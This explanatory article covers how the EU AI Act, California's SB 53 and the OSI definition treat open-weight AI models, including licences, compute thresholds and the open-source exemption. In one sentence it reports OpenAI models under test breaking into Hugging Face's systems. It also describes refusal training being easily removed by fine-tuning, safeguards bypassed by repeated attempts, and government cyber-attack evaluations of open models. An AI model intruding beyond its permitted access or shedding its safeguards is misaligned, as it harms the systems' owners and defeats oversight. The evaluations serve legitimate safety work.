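# How AI model laws treat open-source and open-weight models

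## Open models and the laws that regulate models

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. With ChatGPT and most other well-known AI products, the company keeps the model on its own servers, and customers use it through an app or a paid connection. Since 2024, the European Union, California and several other jurisdictions have adopted laws that place duties on developers of AI models, regardless of how the models are later used. Each of these laws determines, explicitly or by default, which duties apply to developers who give their models away.

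### Weights, training and forms of release

A large language model is essentially a file of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm processes large amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions or trillions of these weights until the model can predict and then generate humanlike text. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to dials. They hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run the model.

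Training a leading model from scratch is expensive, but fine-tuning it afterwards costs little. Fine-tuning means continuing the training briefly on a small set of new data, so that the model learns the vocabulary of tax law, for example, or stops refusing certain requests. *Beyond the Binary*, a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the cost and effort of altering a model's outputs in this way as minimal.

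Several laws classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it without testing the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the largest models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that eight open-weight models released from May 2025 to January 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, were each trained with between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about half of the European threshold and a twentieth of the Californian one. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, a closed model from 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

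Developers release models to different degrees. Epoch distinguishes between models that nobody outside the company can use, models that customers can reach only through an API (a connection for sending requests to the developer's servers), models with downloadable weights and restrictions on use, and models with downloadable weights and no such restrictions. GPT-5.5 is in the API group, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is in the restricted group, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is in the unrestricted group. A few developers also publish their training data and code. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without these, even if they can freely run and modify it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained to Scientific American that people keep confusing "open weight" with "open source". The difference matters in law because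 an exemption for open-source models does not necessarily cover every model whose weights are public.

### Duties on developers and duties on uses

Some laws place duties on a model's developer, who may have to document how it trained the model, test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents, even if nobody has yet built a product on the model. Other duties apply to particular uses of a model. If a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan, rules on credit decisions bind the bank, whether it rents the model from OpenAI or downloaded it for free. The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rules.

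Open release has little effect on duties that apply to the use of a model, because regulators can still inspect the organization using it, such as a bank. It affects developers' duties much more. The developer of an open model can meet duties that end at release as well as any other developer can. But some duties continue after release and depend on the developer still controlling the model, which is no longer the case once other people have copies of the weights.

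Lawmakers have treated open models in three ways. The EU AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some duties if the models meet its definition of free and open-source. SB 53 has no such exemption, but it applies only to developers who train above its compute threshold, and most open models fall below that. The third approach is to treat open and closed models alike, as China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services do, according to Özcan and colleagues.

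For a small developer, an exemption and a high threshold have much the same effect. But a threshold stops protecting an open model once its developer crosses it, while an exemption applies at any size unless the law withdraws it, as the European law does for models with systemic risk.

### What changes when weights are public

Most disputes about these laws arise because copying the weights costs almost nothing, anyone with a copy can alter it, and the developer cannot see or stop what people do with it.

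A weights file can be copied like any other file, and the copies survive if the developer deletes the original. But running a large model requires powerful hardware. Moonshot's largest model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at four bits each, which makes a file of about 1.4 terabytes. Dell lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips for running it. Such requirements keep the largest open models from ordinary users for a time, though hardly from companies or governments. The delay is short. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the frontier (the most capable models of the day) within a year.

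Safety researchers worry most that people can alter open-weight models. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but that training sits in the same weights that anyone can now edit. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that someone with access to the weights can often easily reverse this training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts, without editing the weights. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this by fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

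A closed developer can monitor requests, block suspicious ones, ban a user, repair a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model altogether, because all requests pass through its servers. AISI notes that a developer who releases weights gives up these options permanently. A licence can forbid certain uses, but somebody has to enforce it. According to Özcan and colleagues, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited military use. The developer does keep control over any service it hosts itself. Moonshot, for example, sells access to K3 over its own API and can monitor and ban customers there, as OpenAI can. A regulator can therefore act on that service, but neither the regulator nor Moonshot can reach the copies on other people's machines.

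The same three facts are why people want open models. The benefits AISI lists are private hosting with no data going back to the developer, adaptation to specific tasks, a base that the provider cannot change or discontinue, and safety research that needs access to the weights. An incident in July 2026 shows how the benefit and the difficulty are connected. OpenAI models under test had broken into Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open models, and Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that those models' safeguards hindered the work, because it meant submitting real attack commands and the providers could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in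 hours instead of days. No developer could refuse the request, and none could have refused an attacker running the same model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The measured gap between open models and the best closed ones is a matter of months. If it were years, how laws treat open models would matter little, because people would have seen the dangers of a given level of ability in closed models long before the weights of a comparable model became public.

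The broadest estimate comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI. It uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

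The figure depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of their statistical resamplings, which is a generous standard. When they required its estimated score to be higher than the leader's, the lag grew to six months. They also warn that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so the true gap may be larger than the public one. *How far behind are open models*, a separate comparison on LessWrong, similarly finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But it notes that people often run private tests of Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and if those companies serve a degraded version, the model looks worse than it is.

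On security, AISI's July 2026 study measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single vulnerability, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations, and it warns against applying either figure to other abilities. It also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so the lag may be slightly overstated.

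It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's earlier internal tests, which covered models released from January to September 2025, put the cyber lag at six to ten months, so open models have gained ground on its measure. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. In October 2026, Epoch put the lag on its cyber index at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The AISI and Epoch cyber figures come from different tests, so together they don't show a trend. The lag has stayed under a year on all these measures, while the frontier has advanced quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI declines to predict when open models will make similar jumps.

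AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. During the lag, a new ability is available only through services that monitor use and can ban users, but most legislatures need longer than that to pass a statute. Open models are good enough to do damage where defenders are slow. In a late October 2026 study listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

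### The release of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. At first it offered the model only through its own services, and within three days it had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. On 27 July it published the weights, as WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) reported, making K3 the largest open-weight model in the world.

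Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card released with the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Most of K3 consists of 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, and the model uses only 16 of them for each fragment of text. The number of active parameters matters legally as well as technically because training compute rises with it. Moonshot released the weights under its own licence, together with a technical report. It also released some of the software it uses to run models at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

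In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally scores above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and below Claude Fable 5. Releasing such a model's weights can make commercial sense. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let Moonshot use computing capacity that other companies have already built, while it still sells subscriptions and API access. American export controls on advanced chips make using that outside capacity more attractive to a Chinese developer.

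AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3 before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model well below the best closed models and above every earlier open model they compared it with. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed it before, and the two strongest of them succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. On a second test, with 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome.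 The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and AISI's *Blog* had listed no fuller test of K3 by late October. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison is of raw ability. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later, as planned.

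By then, American officials were threatening Moonshot with sanctions over claims that it had trained K3 on the outputs of American models, and Uren cited reports that China was considering export controls on its AI technology, including open-weight models.

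## What counts as open

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its developer, Moonshot AI, calls it "open weight" rather than open source. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company with using the term consistently in its own materials. Other model developers have been less careful, and until late 2024 it was hard to correct them because "open source AI" had no agreed definition.

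The two most important definitions of open are now those of the Open Source Initiative and the EU AI Act. The Initiative's definition is stricter about training data but has no legal force of its own. The Act's definition is stricter about making money from the model, and a provider whose model meets it is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

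The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has long set the standard for what counts as open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, an AI system is open source if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes.

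These freedoms come from the free software movement, where they depend on access to source code. A programmer fixing a bug needs the code that people wrote, since the compiled program that the computer runs is of little help. OSI raised the same problem for AI in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, an explanatory page, and concluded that fixing a buggy AI system takes more than the weights. The developer must also release the complete code used to train and run the system, including any code that filtered the data, and what OSI calls "data information".

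Data information is a description of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, but does not have to release the data itself. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

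The same requirements apply to parts of a system. Under the definition, developers can call weights "open source" only if they also release the code used to produce them and information about the training data. Few developers publish that much about their training, so most open-weight models probably don't meet the definition, however permissive their licences.

The compromise on data drew criticism from both directions. Some people wanted the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to require the training data itself, because without it nobody can fully reproduce a system or check its security. OSI replies that this would confine open-source AI to systems trained only on open data, which it considers a tiny niche. An article published by All Things Open, an organiser of open-source conferences, adds that EU copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them, so a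 duty to publish the data could force developers to break the law. Such a duty would also rule out open-source models trained on private data such as medical records.

The legal argument is persuasive, but it leaves a gap in the definition. If a developer cannot share some of the training data, a skilled person cannot train on that data, even with a perfect description of it. They would have to use similar data instead, and OSI gives no measure of how close the result must come to the original.

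Other critics say the definition asks too much of companies that release weights but don't disclose their training data. OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* named Meta as a company whose models do not fit. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, told ITPro for *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that OSI was taking a "one size fits all" approach when it should have described a spectrum. The definition also has prominent supporters, including Mozilla, the research lab EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineering team, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), the think tank Open Future said the definition's main value was its clear position on what is *not* open-source AI.

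Companies still often use "open source" more loosely, for any model whose weights people can download, whatever the licence forbids.

### The definition in the AI Act

Article 53(2) of the AI Act sets the conditions for the Act's open-source exception. The European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces the text as it stood in July 2026. The provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

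Three recitals, the explanatory passages that come before the articles of an EU law, add detail. Under recital 102, users must be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model or modified versions of it. It also treats a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, and this transparency is the main reason for lifting transparency duties. Recital 103 deals with money, and recital 104 repeats that a provider cannot rely on open release alone to escape its duties if the model presents a systemic risk.

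The EU AI Act's definition looks similar to OSI's, but it omits the freedom to study the system and doesn't require developers to release training code or information about training data. The Act separately requires every provider of a general-purpose model, open or closed, to publish a summary of the training content. A model can therefore be open source under EU law but fail OSI's definition. The reverse is also possible, since OSI's definition allows developers to charge for a copy.

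The Act does not explain what makes a licence "free and open-source", but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do, in a chapter on the exemption. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, and it has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

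The European Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025 and promised to review them, but it does not appear to have revised them so far. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* page still offered the 2025 version for download in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but its description matches the 2025 text, and the second date may be the original one with the wrong year. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, did not change Article 53.

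### Access, use, modification and distribution

The Commission interprets the four rights one by one, and a licence that lacks any of them fails.

Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may check users' identities for safety or security reasons, but it may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence that shuts out everyone in the EU would presumably not qualify. Modification means that anyone may alter the model freely. For use, the provider must guarantee that it will not rely on its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. Distribution means that people can pass the model on, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author and keeping the copyright notice.

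The Commission also gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that start above a certain number of users, such as a duty to obtain an additional licence
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The guidelines seem to contradict themselves on restrictions of use. Paragraph 80 allows none except those that ensure attribution or keep the model and its derivatives under the same or comparable terms. Paragraph 84 lets licensors forbid uses that seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the ban is proportionate to the danger and its criteria are objective and don't unfairly single out particular users. The two paragraphs are compatible only if paragraph 84 is an exception to paragraph 80.

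It is unclear which use restrictions the Commission's exception allows. A ban on using a model to build biological weapons would surely qualify. A ban on all military use is more doubtful, because it excludes a whole category of users, even for harmless tasks such as translation. The Commission is more lenient here than OSI, which sets the standard for open source. OSI accepts neither ban, because its definition guarantees use for any purpose.

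Share-alike terms, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the original conditions, raise a similar problem. The Commission accepts these terms in paragraph 80. But in paragraph 82 it writes that recipients should be able to release modified versions under different terms, "including closed-source proprietary terms", which share-alike licences are meant to prevent. A reservation at the end of that sentence resolves the conflict by leaving the restrictions accepted in paragraph 80 intact.

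The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, takes the passage to mean that a licence still counts as open source if it *permits* proprietary versions. This reading is more sensible because it lets both permissive and share-alike licences qualify, and the Commission lists share-alike among the ordinary terms of open-source licences. A cautious provider may still prefer a permissive licence, since nobody could object to it under either paragraph.

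### Money

Article 53(2) does not mention monetisation. The Commission takes this condition from recital 103, and recitals help to interpret an EU law but are not binding. A provider that lost the exemption on this ground alone could argue in court that the Commission had added a condition to the article. Until a court agrees, providers have to take account of the Commission's broad reading.

The Commission counts charging for the model as monetisation. It also counts dual licensing, where academics use the model for free but companies pay, or where payment starts above a certain scale. Paid technical support counts if the model does not work without it, or if users have to buy it to get access. Offering the model only on the provider's own platform counts if users have to pay there or see paid advertising.

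If people have to provide personal data to get the model, the Commission treats this like monetisation, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A lab could ask for identification before a download to keep out malicious users, but it could not use that information for a marketing list.

A model can still count as open if its provider sells support, plug-ins, update systems or premium versions, as long as nobody has to buy them and the free model remains usable. The Commission also ignores monetisation in transactions between microenterprises, the EU's category for the smallest firms.

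### What the provider must publish

As well as choosing a suitable licence, the provider has to publish the weights, the architecture and the usage information clearly enough for others to use, modify and distribute the model. At a minimum, the usage information must cover the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also explain how to build the model into an AI system, including the necessary infrastructure and tools.

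A weights file published on its own would fail this test, even under the most permissive licence. Most serious releases should pass easily, because developers want people to use their models and usually publish a model card with much of this information. None of it covers what the developer trained the model on.

### Four licences

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a very common software licence that lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the licensed material, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. GLM-5.2 passes the Commission's licence test because the licence grants all four required rights, contains no fee or threshold, and has only one condition, a form of attribution that the Commission accepts. But the MIT licence does not require Z.ai to release training code or data information, so it cannot by itself make the model open source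 in OSI's sense.

Meta's Llama licences let most people use and modify the models for free. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released the model must request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Although only a handful of companies are that large, Meta cannot claim the open-source exemption for a model with this clause, because the European Commission judges a licence by its terms and lists an almost identical clause as disqualifying.

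Responsible-AI licences are harder to judge. A typical example is the OpenRAIL licence used for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It lets anyone use, modify and share the model, including commercially, but it lists forbidden uses, and anyone who shares the model must include that list in their own terms. OSI would reject any such list. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* requires that the terms for the weights not restrict fields of use or discriminate against people.

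Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a model with prohibited uses counts as open depends on the individual prohibitions. A ban on exploiting children addresses a serious risk and applies equally to everyone. A ban on medical advice is more debatable and may be disproportionate, because it covers a reminder to drink enough water as well as a wrong dose of insulin. A ban on use in law enforcement or asylum decisions protects fundamental rights but singles out particular authorities. A provider could lose the exemption because of one prohibition that goes too far.

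Providers may not get a clear answer soon. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, has mainly relied on technical talks with companies. The office plans to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

Moonshot has moved further from open source over time. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which Willison quotes. The paragraph required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently. K2's licence arguably meets the Commission's test, because the Commission allows licences to require attribution, although this requirement depended on the product's scale.

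K3's licence does not. It applies a new condition to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, which broadly means selling others access to models that the company hosts. If such a company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Because the threshold counts the whole group's revenue, it also covers a large corporation with a tiny hosting business. Once the condition applies, it covers any commercial purpose, including uses unrelated to hosting.

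This clause requires a separate commercial licence for a particular kind of business, which the Commission lists as a disqualifying term. It also resembles the user threshold on that list, but uses revenue instead of users. If Moonshot charges for the licence, that counts as monetisation too. The safety exception does not cover the clause, because a host with $21 million in revenue is no more dangerous than one with $19 million. K3 is therefore open-weight but not open-source under the AI Act. If it also counts as a model with systemic risk, it would not qualify for the exemption even under a licence that met the Commission's terms.

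### Giving away weights and selling access

Many laboratories give away a model's weights and also sell access to the model through an API. The Commission does not consider this monetisation as long as the download is free and people can use the model without buying anything. It would be monetisation if the model were available only on the laboratory's own paid platform. A laboratory that releases its weights under the MIT licence and sells hosted access to the same weights should therefore keep the exemption.

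Other companies can then host the model. When Moonshot released K3's weights, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, already offered K3 from seven providers. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $15 per million output tokens.

Few people own a computer that can run a model as large as K3, so most have to pay someone for access. Even so, hosting probably doesn't count under the guidelines as a paid service without which the model is not accessible, because the download is still free and users can choose their host. But competition between hosts is important here, and K3's licence, unlike the MIT licence, gives Moonshot a say over which large hosts can compete with it.

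The guidelines allow a laboratory to give away a basic version of a model and sell a stronger premium version, but their chapter on open source does not specify how the exemption applies when both come from the same large pre-training run. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from such a run as a single model, according to the FAQ of its AI Act Service Desk, so only part of that model would be open. The laboratory might be exempt for the free version, for both or for neither.

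### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming the benefits of openness without providing much of it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes it as a way to exploit the AI Act's open-source exemption. The paper is about "avoision", which is conduct that complies with the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. The Act favours open source to promote research, innovation and economic growth. A company could use the exemption yet contribute little to those goals if it withholds parts of the model or its documentation, or limits access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences.

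Yew and colleagues also suggest subtler methods that nobody has studied yet. A company could release a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run. Or it could leave out safety classifiers and watermarking tools, which would make the model hard for other companies to use on the EU market.

The guidelines, which came out a month after Yew and colleagues presented their paper, deal with some of this. They rule out many restrictive licences and treat collecting personal data for commercial gain as monetisation. They do not require a model to be cheap to run or the provider to release safety tools with it.

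There is little evidence that companies open-wash to escape the AI Act. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that few people have documented the practice, and they rely partly on examples from other fields. They point to a financial motive, citing estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models. But the open-source exemption for general-purpose models lifts only a few of the Act's duties, so it would save much less than that.

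Open-washing as marketing is easier to show. Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source for years, although their licences meet neither OSI's definition of open source nor the Commission's. Companies have commercial reasons to want the label, whatever the law says. Yew and colleagues mention, for example, that an open model can attract talented researchers and free work from outside developers, and that a large company can give models away to weaken competitors that need to sell theirs.

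Defenders of partial openness reply that such models are still useful. Zaitsev's idea of a spectrum lends some support to this view, as does the experience of Hugging Face, whose staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse an attack. They needed the weights and permission to use them, and a list of Z.ai's training data would not have helped. The argument is weaker for researchers who want to know whether a model was trained on copyrighted books or on the test questions on which it scored well, because the weights reveal little about the training data.

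Someone can accept this reply and still object to the label, so "open weight" is a useful term. The AI Act, however, has no intermediate category for models that are open in some respects. A developer that publishes its weights, architecture and instructions but keeps one revenue clause in its licence has the same duties under Article 53 as a developer that publishes no weights.

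## What the EU exemption removes and what it leaves

Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act, a developer whose model meets the Act's definition of open source does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. People often confuse this exemption with Articles 2(12) and 25(4), which also favour open-source releases, but those articles cover AI systems and software components and do not relieve the developer of a general-purpose model of its duties for that model.

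### Systems, components and models

In the AI Act, a model is the trained component and a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under Article 2(12), which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in its current wording, the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences". The Act still applies if someone puts the system on the market or into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under the bans in Article 5 or under Article 50, which among other things requires that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine.

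These exceptions leave little for Article 2(12) to remove. It mostly benefits systems such as spam filters, on which the Act places hardly any duties anyway. The French consultancy inno3 also calls the exclusion "largely formal", but wrongly reasons that this is because the copyright policy and the training summary remain mandatory. Those duties fall on providers of models, to whom Article 2(12) never applied. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's opening list of those it covers includes providers of general-purpose models separately from providers of systems.

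The exception for banned practices has become more important for open-source image generators. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A provider breaks the law if it releases a system for this purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without making significant technical changes to it.

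Under Recital 12 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a provider has to take corrective measures when users get around the safeguards, but only measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. The recital suggests tracking and reporting misuse only for providers that keep effective control, for instance through a website. The duty to take corrective measures therefore still applies to open-source developers, but it is adjusted to what they can still do after release.

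Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It exempts suppliers who release "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" to everyone on open-source terms. Someone who maintains an open-source data-cleaning library therefore doesn't need a written agreement with the companies that use it in high-risk systems, but the developer of an open general-purpose model is not exempt.

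The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus replaced this part of Article 25(4). The open-source clause remains, but the list of supplies that require an agreement now includes AI models, which appears to be new. None of the recitals explains the change. It is unclear how a developer that offers a free download would sign agreements with integrators it never meets. Article 53(2) also frees the same developer from preparing information for integrators in general. Lawmakers have time to clarify this, because the Omnibus postponed the chapter that contains Article 25 to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

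### How the exemption entered the Act

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models and no open-source exemption. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed to exclude free and open-source AI components from the Act, but not "foundation models", its term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Developers of foundation models would have had the same duties under any licence.

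Open-source organisations objected. In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future jointly asked the legislators to set proportionate requirements for foundation models and to protect people who share AI components in public repositories. In November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. The French company Mistral, which had released open-weight models, also lobbied against strict rules.

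In December 2023, the negotiators reached a compromise that placed binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models, with fewer duties for open-source models unless they posed a systemic risk. They negotiated behind closed doors, so it is hard to say whose request was decisive.

### The duties the Act lifts

The Act's duties for general-purpose models usually do not apply to small models, so their developers need no exemption. In its guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute to train. There are exceptions both above and below the threshold. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The Commission changed the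 threshold it had first proposed because several of the smaller models it had used as examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

Above this threshold, a provider normally has to keep up-to-date technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says this documentation covers the model's architecture, its training process, the data used to train and test it, and the computing resources and energy consumed. Article 53 also requires it to include the results of the model's evaluations.

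The information for integrators is a separate document that describes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and integration requirements, as well as the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. The provider must offer the document without waiting for a request.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. The AI Office can contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is violating its duties must resign and immediately inform the AI Office.

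The Commission gives the same two reasons for lifting all three duties, both from recital 102: open-source models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and their release already makes them transparent.

The transparency argument is strongest for the duty to inform integrators, who can find much of what they need in the usage information that an exempt provider has to publish. It is weaker for the technical documentation, because nobody can tell from a weights file how the developer tested the model or how much energy the training used. It hardly applies to the duty to appoint a representative, since published weights do not give the AI Office anyone to contact. The case for exempting providers from these last two duties depends mainly on the economic argument. A university group or a small company may be unable to afford the paperwork and a representative, and might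 not release its model in Europe without the exemption.

### The duties that remain

An exempt provider still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law generally allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works, but rights holders can opt out. The policy has to ensure that the provider detects and respects these opt-outs.

The provider also has to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Unlike the technical documentation, this summary is public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template says the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights.

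The Commission keeps both duties because an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. This reasoning is convincing, but it also weakens the case for part of the exemption. The Act lifts the duty to provide technical documentation on the grounds that open models are already transparent, yet that documentation also covers training data, often in more detail than a public summary.

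Exempt providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, because Article 53(2) removes only the two documentation duties in Article 53. The Commission can presumably ask them to show that they qualify for the exemption.

Providers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. An exempt provider mainly needs the copyright chapter. If it doesn't sign the code, it has to demonstrate compliance another way and, the Commission warns, may receive more requests for information.

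The table below compares an exempt model with a closed model and with an open-source model that presents a systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Most of the additional duties for systemic risk come from Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Exempt open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
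|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for integrators, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative for providers outside the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
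| Notification of the Commission, Article 52(1) | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, Article 55(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
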